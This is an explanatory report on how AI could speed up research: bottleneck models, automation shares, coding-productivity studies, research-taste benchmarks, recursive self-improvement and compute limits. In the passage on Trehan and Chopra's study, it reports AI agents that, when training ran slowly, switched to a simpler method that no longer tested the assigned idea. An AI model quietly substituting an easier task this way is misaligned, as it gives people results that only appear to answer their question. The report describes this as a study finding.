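Here θ is the bottleneck parameter, which sets how easily tasks substitute for one another. The result is the arithmetic mean when θ is 1, the geometric mean as θ approaches 0, and the harmonic mean when θ is −1. As θ falls further, the result moves closer to the lowest value, so the weakest task has more influence on it.

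### Jones's model of AI in research

Jones built his 2025 model of AI in research on this family of averages. In the model, the rate of progress is proportional to the mean, with parameter θ, of a laboratory's output across its research tasks. People can do all the tasks equally well. Machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, can do some of them. The laboratory divides a fixed budget to make progress as fast as possible, using a machine only where it produces more per dollar than a person would.

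Besides θ, two quantities determine what AI can achieve. The automation share, γ, is the fraction of research tasks that machines perform. Machine productivity, M, is the average of how much machines produce on those tasks, also with extra weight on the tasks where they produce least. For example, when θ is −1, machines with unlimited productivity on nine tasks and a productivity of 1 on the tenth average only 100.

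Now suppose AI takes over more tasks and machines also become more productive. The rate of progress rises by the factor

speed-up = [λ^(−b) × s × (1 − ρ(1 − γ))/γ + ρ(1 − s)]^(−1/b), with b = θ/(θ − 1)

where λ is the factor by which machine productivity rises, s is the share of research spending that initially goes to machines, and ρ is the share of present human tasks that people still do afterwards. The part with λ represents the tasks that machines do, and ρ(1 − s) represents those left to people. If machine productivity rises without limit, the machine part vanishes and leaves

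maximum speed-up = [ρ(1 − s)]^(−1/b)

Jones usually sets s to one third, because labour makes up about two thirds of R&D spending in American and OECD statistics. When θ is −1, b is 1/2 and the exponent is −2. If machines became infinitely productive at their current tasks but took over no new ones, ρ would be 1 and progress would be (2/3)^(−2) = 2.25 times as fast.

Even this maximum assumes that AI improves everything laboratories now buy other than labour. Much of that money goes to buildings, materials and instruments, and better AI does not make a particle accelerator cheaper. If AI covers only half of the existing machine tasks, the maximum falls to 1.44 times.

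AI can speed up progress much more by taking over human tasks. With unlimited productivity on the tasks it takes over, progress is at most 4 times as fast if AI takes over a quarter of human tasks, and at most 225 times as fast if it takes over 90%. The model gives every human task an equal share of researchers' working time, so "a quarter of human tasks" means work that takes up a quarter of that time, however many separate activities it includes.

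| What AI does with unlimited productivity | θ = −1/2 | θ = −1 | θ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of existing machine tasks | 1.7 times | 1.44 times | 1.3 times |
| All existing machine tasks | 3.4 times | 2.25 times | 1.8 times |
| Those and 25% of human tasks | 8 times | 4 times | 2.8 times |
| Those and 50% of human tasks | 27 times | 9 times | 5.2 times |
| Those and 90% of human tasks | 3,375 times | 225 times | 58 times |

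The table shows why Jones thinks how many tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. A 1% rise in the productivity of all research machines raises the rate of progress by only about a third of 1%, because machines account for a third of spending. This effect shrinks as machines improve, because they then account for a smaller share of spending.

### Why moving money helps

These maximums are higher than a simple harmonic mean would give. In the two-task project, unlimited productivity in analysis doubled the rate of progress. In Jones's model, a laboratory that had spent half its budget on analysis would speed up fourfold, because it could move that money to experiments.

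Suppose a laboratory spends $1 million a year on machines and $2 million on people, with θ at −1. If machine tasks become free and instantaneous, the laboratory no longer has to wait for them. They accounted for a third of its delays, so progress speeds up by a factor of 1.5. The laboratory can also spend the whole $3 million on human tasks, 1.5 times as much as before. Multiplying the two factors gives an overall speedup of 2.25.

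For any negative θ, moving the money contributes a factor of 1/[ρ(1 − s)], and removing the bottleneck contributes that factor raised to the power 1/|θ|. Even if the weakest task alone determined the result, a laboratory in this position could progress 1.5 times as fast by spending its savings on that task.

But the laboratory may not be able to use the money so well. Jones treats wages as given, which he considers a reasonable starting point because R&D is only about 3% of the economy. If AI transformed a whole field at once, though, many laboratories would try to hire the same experimentalists. The burden of knowledge would worsen the shortage, since a statistician whose work AI has taken over cannot quickly learn to culture cells. Wages for the remaining tasks would rise and absorb part of the gain until enough people had retrained.

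Spending more also does not speed up every task. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, however many doctors work on it. In fields where such tasks are the bottleneck, the simple harmonic mean may be more accurate than Jones's maximums.

### How much automation a tenfold rise needs

Jones defines "transformative" AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast. He chose this target partly because growth became roughly 10 to 20 times faster after the Industrial Revolution. If machine productivity is unlimited, we can set the maximum speed-up to 10 and solve for ρ. The last column of the table is based on the stricter assumption that AI cannot improve half of the existing machine tasks.

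| Bottleneck parameter | Human tasks AI must take over | If AI cannot improve half of machine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| θ = −1/2 | 30% | 55% |
| θ = −1 | 53% | 78% |
| θ = −2 | 68% | 93% |

When θ is −1, the 53% figure assumes that money moves to the remaining human tasks, giving them a little over three times as much as before. If each task had to keep its old budget, AI would need to take on more than 85% of human tasks.

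Assuming unlimited productivity is extreme, and it isn't necessary if AI takes over enough tasks. Suppose machines initially do half of all research tasks and account for a third of the spending, and θ is −1. If AI takes over 60% of human tasks, machines must become about 116 times as productive to make progress ten times as fast. At 80%, they must become about 11 times as productive, and at 100% only 4.4 times. If AI takes over less than about 53% of human tasks, progress can't become ten times as fast, however productive machines become.

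How much automation speeds up progress depends on how much more machines produce per dollar than people do. With the same starting values, existing machines produce on average four times as much per dollar as people would on the same tasks. If AI with that advantage took over all the remaining work, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If machines only matched people's output per dollar, replacing everybody would not speed up progress.

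Amodei has imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a brilliant AI system working at 10 to 100 times human speed. In Jones's model, with θ at −1, even these systems could not speed up progress tenfold if researchers still had to do more than about half of their present tasks away from a computer. The systems could still make a large difference. Jones points out that raising productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year would multiply living standards nearly 50 times over 150 years, compared with about 14.5 times at the old rate.

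### How strong the bottlenecks are

The results depend heavily on θ, and the evidence about it is thin. The most direct estimate comes from Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, who in 2019 examined how the people in a team combine to produce its results. According to Jones, they analysed hundreds of scientific and technological fields separately and found a negative θ in every one, with a median of about −1.

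This is useful evidence that a strong colleague cannot fully make up for a weak one, but it is weaker evidence about AI. The estimates come from differences among people who each do a mixture of tasks, so they do not measure how very fast coding combines with slow experiments. Researchers also differ from one another far less than an AI system may differ from a person. Using the estimates to predict the effect of unlimited productivity means extrapolating well beyond the data.

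Jones also reasons about θ from the damage a mistake can do. A rocket with no engine does not fly, however good its other parts are, so a project in which any failed task ruins the result must have a θ of 0 or below. This is why he distrusts AI test scores, which are arithmetic averages. A system that gets 98% on an exam has done very well, but failing 2% of the tasks in a research project can ruin the result.

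However, the rocket example does not prove that θ is as low as −1, because the geometric mean also falls to zero when one task fails. With that mean, unlimited productivity on one task still brings unlimited progress. One failed task could therefore ruin a project even if no bottleneck caps the gains from AI.

As evidence, Jones points to tools that have already improved enormously, such as statistical software, which brought no obvious leap in economists' understanding of the economy. In his San Francisco talk, he concluded that "bottlenecks kill infinities" after noting that astronomers with superb telescopes still struggle with dark matter and biologists with superb microscopes still cannot cure many diseases.

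The argument from software makes a θ of 0 or more hard to believe, but it doesn't narrow the value much further. Suppose calculation once took up a third of economists' research spending and then became free. Progress would have become 3.4 times as fast if θ were −1/2, 2.25 times as fast if it were −1, and 1.8 times as fast if it were −2. Spread over 50 years, even the largest of these speedups would raise the rate of progress by only about 2.5% a year, and nobody can measure economic understanding well enough to tell the three apart.

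Experiments could provide a better estimate of θ. Jones suggests starting from benchmarks such as PaperBench, which divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks that people can grade separately. Researchers could vary how much AI help a team gets on particular tasks and measure the effect on the whole replication. The resulting estimate would be based on machines, but it would apply only to replication in machine learning, so other fields would need their own experiments.

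### When AI changes which tasks researchers need

The software argument has another weakness. Before computers, economists asked questions that needed less calculation instead of inverting huge matrices by hand. Comparing the computer with a person doing the same calculation therefore exaggerates how much time the computer saved. It also leaves out the questions that economists could ask only once they had computers. More generally, AI may change which tasks research needs, while Jones's calculations keep the tasks fixed.

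Such changes can help or hinder. Bronwyn Hall, an economist who commented on Jones's paper, discussed particle physics, where computers transformed some central tasks. Jones reports her as saying that people still do a large share of the important work and that new tools can create new tasks for them. If a detector records far more collisions, for instance, people have to decide which ones are worth keeping. Automation would then advance more slowly than a list of the old tasks suggests.

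AI could also make a human task unnecessary. If a simulation predicted a drug's side effects reliably, researchers might skip some of the animal experiments. One way to account for this is to define tasks broadly. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), a study of automation across the American economy, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti treat inventions as new procedures for old tasks. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. By the same reasoning, finding out whether a drug is safe remains one task, and the simulation is a new way of doing it.

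If tasks are this broad, the objection is mostly about the automation share. Someone who expects simulation to replace experiments expects AI to take over tasks that Jones would leave to people. That may be right even if θ stays at −1.

Another objection is that people and AI often work on a task together. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that Charles Jones and Tonetti assign each task either to people or to machines, and asks what would happen if AI also made people better at the bottleneck tasks. In Benjamin Jones's model, when machines have unlimited productivity, doubling people's productivity on the remaining tasks doubles the rate of progress. If AI took over a quarter of human tasks and also doubled people's productivity on the rest, the maximum at θ = −1 would rise from 4 times to 8 times.

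Researchers may use AI assistants on nearly every task. An assistant that helps a biologist plan better experiments relieves a bottleneck, even though the biologist still has to carry them out. Estimates that count only the tasks AI can take over will therefore be too low, perhaps by a lot in fields where better planning would prevent many failed experiments.

### Why the gain can fade

All the speed-ups given so far are for the moment AI improves, before faster progress has changed anything else. The later speed-up depends on whether progress makes further progress harder.

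Jones uses a number, φ, to describe how past progress affects further progress. If Z is the level of the outcome, such as productivity or survival, then the amount of progress from a given research effort is proportional to Z^φ. When φ is negative, each advance makes the next one smaller for the same effort, as the fishing-out explanation predicts. Growth in the economy and in chip density is usually measured in percentages, and the percentage growth from a given effort falls as Z rises whenever φ is below 1. Research by Bloom and colleagues suggests that φ is below 1 for both.

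Bloom and colleagues estimated in the published version of their study that every 1% of progress in the whole economy lowers research productivity by about 3.1%. Suppose the economy's productivity has been growing at 1% a year, sustained by research effort growing at 3.1% a year. AI then suddenly makes all research ten times as productive and improves no further. Growth jumps to 10% a year, but the faster progress uses up the easier ideas, so growth falls to about 4.4% after five years and 2.9% after ten, and eventually returns to 1%. Productivity ends up about twice as high as it would have been without AI, which is a large gain but far smaller than if growth had stayed at 10%.

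To keep growth at 10% under the same assumptions, AI would have to raise research productivity by about another 28% every year. The calculation leaves out any extra research that a richer economy could afford, so growth might fade more slowly than this. It also applies an estimate from a period of slow growth to much faster growth. Still, for rapid progress to last, AI would have to provide a large gain at the start and then keep improving or keep taking over tasks.

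### Bottlenecks across the economy

Research results then have to raise productivity in an economy with its own bottlenecks. Benjamin Jones calls this a "double bottleneck", because slow tasks hold back each research field and slow-moving sectors hold back the economy. Health may work similarly, since a person cured of heart disease can still die of cancer.

Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease when it occurs in the wider economy. When an industry becomes very productive, its products become cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, and its further progress adds less to growth. Suppose AI raises productivity growth from 2% to 20% a year in half of the economy and leaves the other half at 2%. Overall growth is 11% at first. If the sectors combine with θ = −1 and workers and capital can move freely between them, growth falls to about 5% after 20 years and 2.7%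 after 40, because the slow half takes up a growing share of spending.

Computers have followed this pattern. In his San Francisco talk, Benjamin Jones said that the number of calculations a dollar buys has risen by a factor of about 10^17 over five decades, while productivity across the economy has roughly tripled. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of American business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even as computers became widespread.

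Charles Jones and Tonetti measure bottlenecks with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is related to θ by θ = (σ − 1)/σ, so a σ of 0.5 is the same as a θ of −1. They use a σ of 0.3, or a θ of about −2.3, which means stronger bottlenecks than Benjamin Jones usually assumes. They base this choice mainly on studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour, which find values from about 0.3 to 0.7. They treat these values as upper limits on σ. Like the estimates from research teams, this is indirect evidence about AI.

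With that value, unlimited productivity in software, which is about 2% of the American economy, would raise total output by less than 1%. Unlimited productivity in all work that people could do remotely on a computer, which Charles Jones and Tonetti put at a third of the economy, would raise it by 18%.

The 18% is too low as a prediction because the calculation assumes nothing else changes. Millions of people whose work AI had taken over would presumably do something else. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the same formula would give a gain of about 48%. The extra gain again comes from moving resources, and it would take years of retraining.

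### How quickly the last tasks disappear

Charles Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future with a model in which machines gradually take over more tasks in both research and production. Automation produces more ideas, which improve machines and lead to more automation. In one version, machines improve relative to people by 3.6% a year, the same rate as in American business as a whole since 1950. Growth then rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without any acceleration.

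In the other version, machines in every industry improve relative to people by 9.5% a year, as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. No real economy can have infinite income, so this result mainly shows that the model stops working once machines can do everything.

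Both versions have the same σ, so strong bottlenecks alone do not imply slow growth. How quickly machines take over the remaining tasks matters at least as much. But even a few permanent bottlenecks would eventually limit growth. If machines did 95% of tasks with unlimited productivity and could never do the rest, output would be about 3.6 times as high, and growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the last 5%.

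These results should be treated with some caution because they rest on an uncertain history of automation. Charles Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks American industries had automated in each period, and they call the result a "heroic measurement". By these estimates, the automated share of tasks in American business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They also warn in the March 2026 version of the study that the numbers may change.

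Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) makes the argument with less mathematics. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Large gains require machines that can do the great majority of such tasks. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) infers from the essay that AI will add only modestly to growth for at least the next decade or two. That forecast fits the simulation based on American business as a whole, but not the one based on the computer industry.

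Critics mostly dispute how long the remaining tasks will last. Coey points out that new ideas in the simulations improve machines generally, whereas firms would have strong reasons to aim their research at the tasks holding them back. This would make the bottlenecks shorter-lived, though it cannot help with a task that nobody knows how to automate. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) discusses a later version of the study, in which σ is 0.2 and the fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, because general-purpose robots could match human workers by about 2030. On that view, energy and other physical inputs would become the main bottlenecks, and a low σ for human work would no longer matter much.

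## AI research: faster coding, limited compute and feedback

AI research involves little physical work. Researchers write code, run experiments and read the results on computers, so AI could take over the remaining human tasks sooner than in most other fields. AI research also produces better AI, so a speed-up could lead to further speed-ups.

### How heavy the burden of knowledge is in AI

AI is a young field. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, dates from 2017, and newcomers can ignore much of the research that came before it. New methods have often replaced old ones instead of adding to them. Neural networks, for example, made decades of hand-written rules for recognising images and translating sentences largely unnecessary. In Jones's model, the depth of knowledge can therefore grow slowly even when the technology improves quickly. So the burden is probably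 lighter in AI than in drug discovery, but confirming this would require repeating Jones's tests on AI researchers.

Even so, research productivity in AI seems to fall faster than in any of the cases that Bloom and colleagues studied. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use an estimate that software efficiency triples every year, so training a model to a given level takes a third of the compute (computing power) it took a year earlier. They assume that research effort, including both people and compute, has also tripled each year. If effort triples each year while the growth rate stays the same, research productivity halves in under eight months, compared with ten years for chips. Productivity falls this fast mainly because progress is so rapid. Each 1% of progress lowers research productivity by about 1%, which is between the figures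 for chips and for the whole economy.

The burden of knowledge is light in AI research, so it cannot explain much of this fall. More likely causes are that the easiest ideas have already been found, researchers duplicate each other's work, and experiments cost more as models grow. A large gain therefore has to come from AI doing the research itself, rather than from easing the burden of knowledge, and so far AI has contributed most to coding.

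### From faster coding to finished software

In early 2025, AI did not reliably help experienced programmers. METR ran a trial in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in code they knew well, with AI allowed on a randomly chosen subset. According to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review of such studies, the developers were 19% slower with AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. These developers may have been unusually hard to help, because they already knew most of what an assistant could tell them. In three larger trials, with nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another big company, AI raised the number of completed pull requests by 26% (a pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review).

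Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers in a May 2026 METR survey estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. AI models had improved greatly since METR's earlier trial, but that trial is also a good reason to distrust people's own estimates.

Records of actual work from the same period show a large increase in output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The average active developer made 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026.

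Some of that increase reached everyone at once and may have had other causes. When He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers whose AI use had not changed in the same months, they estimated that AI had made each user about 1.5 times as productive by this measure. The true effect at the company could be between 1.5 and 2.1 times, depending on how much of the shared increase was due to AI. Two more cautious methods gave an average gain from adopting AI of only 14% to 18%, and neither result was clearly distinguishable from zero. The researchers think these methods wrongly attribute part of AI's effect to the general upswing of early 2026.

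The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that developers later reversed did not rise. But the load on each reviewer doubled, and the share of pull requests that a human colleague reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

In the study by He and colleagues, AI raised output by 44% in code collections started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. AI laboratories work largely with new code, so their gain may be closer to 44%. Managers had the largest gain, at 86%. The researchers suggest that AI let managers who had written little code contribute more. If so, AI replaced knowledge that these managers lacked or had let lapse.

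More code does not bring a proportional increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Those figures are consistent with coding taking a little over a third of development time and nothing else getting faster. Downloads did not rise as much as releases, so some of the extra releases may have had few users.

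Public code for AI research shows less AI use than code at the company studied by He and colleagues. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined about 2,100 open-source repositories from 224 organisations and found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period studied, compared with about 90% at the company. The 17% figure is probably too low, because AI-written code does not always leave a trace.

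### The laboratories' own figures

AI companies report larger gains than most outside studies. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Favaro and Clark, also writing for Anthropic, reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In July, OpenAI said the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

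None of these figures measures how much faster AI improves. Lines of code measure output, and OpenAI's figure shows how much AI its researchers use rather than how much they benefit from it. Anthropic's fourfold gain comes closest, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate.

Even if people really did their work four times as fast, whole projects would speed up by less, because experiments would still take as long to run. If people's work took up one month of a three-month project, the project would go only 1.33 times as fast. To do much better, the laboratory would have to learn more from each experiment.

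### Designing experiments and choosing problems

AI now seems to be better than most experts at designing experiments, at least on small problems. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks, with at least two experts per task. A model or an expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, but the same AI coding agent always ran the experiments, so that coding skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip.

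The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best expert's score on each task with less than half the compute, an efficiency gain of 2.3 times. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. The efficiency estimate is imprecise because there were only eight tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

By this measure, the efficiency of leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025. At that rate, efficiency would rise 16-fold in a year. But the models' final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The trends can differ because scores often rise slowly late in an attempt, so a model that finishes slightly ahead of the expert may have passed the expert's final score much earlier. The trend in final scores is probably a better guide to how much more the models can discover.

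In *TasteVal*, people chose the problems. Choosing a problem worth solving is harder to test because experts disagree. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, where the task is to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers would prefer. Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would agree with the test's answers only 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate comparison by Favaro and Clark, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

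Chen (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, found that strong models suggest reasonable ideas but cover a narrower range than people do. This weakens the hope that AI will combine distant fields and adds to the risk that researchers who consult similar models will all try the same things.

Complete projects are harder still. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had AI agents attempt four machine-learning papers with little human help, and three attempts failed. In one, the agents were supposed to test a combination of two existing methods, but when the training program ran too slowly, they switched to a simpler, standard approach that no longer tested the idea. A conference that required AI systems to be the first authors accepted the fourth paper. The agents ran on models from 2025, so their failures are better evidence of what can go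 wrong in a long project than of how often it goes wrong now.

More recent tests still find weaknesses. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tried models on its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In October 2026, the best models met about two thirds of Epoch's requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 percentage points higher than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two were about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

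These results are compatible with *TasteVal*, whose tasks had a fixed goal and a score that a model could use to check whether an experiment had helped. Much of Epoch's work has no such score, and neither does deciding what an AI laboratory should study next.

### When faster research feeds on itself

Better AI can do more AI research, which produces still better AI. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

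Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips never changes. Each time software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling takes more work than the last. Progress accelerates if the next doubling takes less than twice as much work, because the larger workforce finishes it sooner, and slows if it takes more than twice as much.

Economists usually express this as the return to research, the number of doublings in software efficiency that each doubling of research effort brings. Progress accelerates if the return is above 1. With A for software efficiency and r for the return,

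growth rate of A = constant × A^(1 − 1/r)

When r is above 1, the exponent is positive, so growth speeds up as A rises. The table shows five doublings for r = 1.5 and for r = 0.75, with the first doubling taking 12 months in each case.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Work needed, return 1.5 | Months, return 1.5 | Work needed, return 0.75 | Months, return 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
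| Second | 2 | 1.6 | 9.5 | 2.5 | 15 |
| Third | 4 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 6.3 | 19 |
| Fourth | 8 | 4 | 6 | 16 | 24 |
| Fifth | 16 | 6.3 | 4.8 | 40 | 30 |

Software becomes 32 times as efficient in about 40 months if the return is 1.5, and in about 100 months if it is 0.75. If the return stayed at 1.5, efficiency would become infinite before the end of the fifth year. That is impossible, so the return must fall below 1 at some point, but a great deal could change first.

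### Which side of the threshold AI is on

Past progress puts the return close to 1. Cunningham and colleagues use exactly 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. But estimates of software progress range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, which would put the return between about 0.8 and 2.1. The lower estimate comes from a study of efficiency in the main phase of training for the largest models, and the higher one comes from a study that covers the whole process of building a model. The evidence does not show which side of the threshold the return is on.

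The simple runs also assume that AI does all the research, but people still do much of it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how much each improvement in AI raises research effort. They measure improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate that doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. For progress to accelerate by itself, that gain must roughly double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

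On generous assumptions, each point has actually added about 9% to productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on programmers' productivity. The 9% figure assumes that Anthropic's staff have since become four times as productive. To pass the threshold over those 16 points, they would have had to become roughly ten times as productive.

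This is reasonable but not strong evidence that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself. If the return to research were 2.1 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, and 9% would be enough. On the other hand, the fourfold gain is probably too high, and it applies to people's work rather than to all research effort. Cunningham and colleagues think recent improvements in AI help research more than earlier ones did, so an average since early 2025 may understate the present figure.

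Feedback can matter a good deal even below the threshold. At 9% a point and a return of 1, a 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.56% through better AI research, then another 0.3%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. Growth in staff and chips would eventually bring more than twice as much progress as it would without feedback, but progress would still slow if that growth stopped.

Feedback could also produce a burst of progress that soon ends. AI is likely to help most where it can easily check its own results, such as making programs run faster on existing chips. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed. Further gains then stop unless AI also improves other parts of the process, such as the design of new models.

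Better technology lets a given amount of compute do more AI research, and it also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models these two effects separately. Getting more research from the same compute is of limited use while the tasks left to people remain a bottleneck.

### Whether researchers can replace chips

The model in that paper leaves out experiments, which many economists see as the most serious obstacle. An AI system may produce an idea for a better training method in seconds, but testing it can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. If the number of chips is fixed, a million extra researchers may spend most of their time waiting for chips.

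How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between researchers and compute. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. If the two count equally and a laboratory gets 100 times as many researchers but no more compute, research effort rises about 35-fold when σ is 2.6 but less than doubles when σ is 0.5.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when feedback would accelerate progress for different values of σ. If σ is above 1, the condition is the same as before: the return to research must exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, extra researchers count only in proportion to labour's weight in research, so with a weight of one third, the return would have to exceed 3. If σ is below 1, the supply of chips caps research effort. Progress could then accelerate without limit only if past improvements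 made new ones easier to find, and in that case human researchers alone could already have started an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, and studies of past software progress do not support it.

Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If laboratories responded by buying much more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 this way.

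Whitfill and Wu's second estimate accounted for the growing size of models. An experiment on a leading model needed far more compute in 2024 than in 2016, so a laboratory could have many more chips and still be unable to run more of these experiments. Counting these experiments instead of raw compute gave an estimate of −0.10 for σ. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

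The two estimates point to opposite conclusions, and the data are too weak to choose between them. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and the employee numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training. This assumption is a particular problem for the second estimate, which adjusts for training compute after using the same figures to calculate research compute. The variation that remains depends largely on how many people the companies employed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training compute changed over time.

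Later figures make the assumed ratio look doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) cite Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for the final training of models it released. The rest went to experiments and other training. Whitfill and Wu, two of the study's co-authors, say in it that their earlier findings were inconclusive.

### How each side replies

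Some people doubt that compute is a strict limit, because researchers can learn more from the chips they have. Better researchers choose more informative experiments, stop failing ones sooner and test ideas on small models first. *tastybench toward measuring research taste in llm* describes good judgment about experiments as a multiplier on compute. *TasteVal* supports this, since using a model that needs less than half as much compute as an expert helps that kind of work more than doubling the number of chips would.

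This reply is compatible with Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. Their model includes a factor for how well researchers can predict the behaviour of a large model from a small one. If researchers can learn the same from experiments a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many. The estimate holds this factor constant, but AI could improve it.

Those who expect compute to be the bottleneck answer that some improvements appear only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that software progress has been faster for large models than for small ones, so small experiments may miss the most useful ideas. The experiments in *TasteVal* were very small by the standards of a leading laboratory, so they cannot show whether Claude Opus 5.5's advantage would carry over to larger ones.

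Better software may also need more compute before it is of any use. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where A is software efficiency and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes capability ten times as high. Raising A further, from 100 to 1,000, does nothing until the laboratory has more chips. Real software is unlikely to hit such a hard limit, but if it behaves at all like this, an acceleration without new chips would fade sooner than the return to research suggests.

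In practice, the number of chips is not fixed. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year, and better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. This makes rapid progress possible even if researchers cannot substitute for compute. This feedback would be slower, though, because companies have to raise money, make chips and build data centres. Local opposition can also get in the way: at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026.

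Laboratories could narrow the disagreement by giving randomly chosen teams more researchers, more compute or both. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper alternative of asking research managers how much more progress they would make in each case. If doubling the researchers alone would bring nearly as much extra progress as doubling both, compute is not much of a bottleneck. If it would bring almost no extra progress, faster AI research will require more chips.

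## Mathematics and laboratory science compared

AI researchers need chips to try out their ideas, so a shortage could hold them back. Mathematicians have hardly any such constraint, because a proof is finished once the argument is complete, with no wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. If AI can offset the burden of knowledge anywhere, the effect should appear early in mathematics. Drug development is close to the opposite extreme, since experiments take up most of the time.

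### Famous problems solved in 2026

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and AI companies use them to test their models. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open ones, but the model had actually found older papers containing the solutions. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who keeps a public list of the problems, had marked them as open because he did not know of those papers. The search was still useful. The mathematical literature is so large that answers to well-known questions can go unnoticed, and a model that finds them relieves part of the burden of knowledge even if it discovers nothing new.

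A real discovery followed in 2026. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than a suitable square grid, for which the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. *OpenAI Model Cracks An 80-Year Math Problem No Human Could Solve* reports that OpenAI announced a counterexample on 20 May. An unreleased OpenAI model found it without human help, using algebraic number theory, and the proof passed an external review.

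The Navier–Stokes equations describe fluid flow, and mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow can break down under them, for example by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. According to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI set about 10,000 AI agents to work on the problem on 28 August, and within 88 hours they had proved that a breakdown can happen. That is up to 880,000 hours of work, or a century for one agent working without a break, though many of the agents presumably repeated each other's efforts. Few other kinds of research can do so much work in four days just by adding workers.

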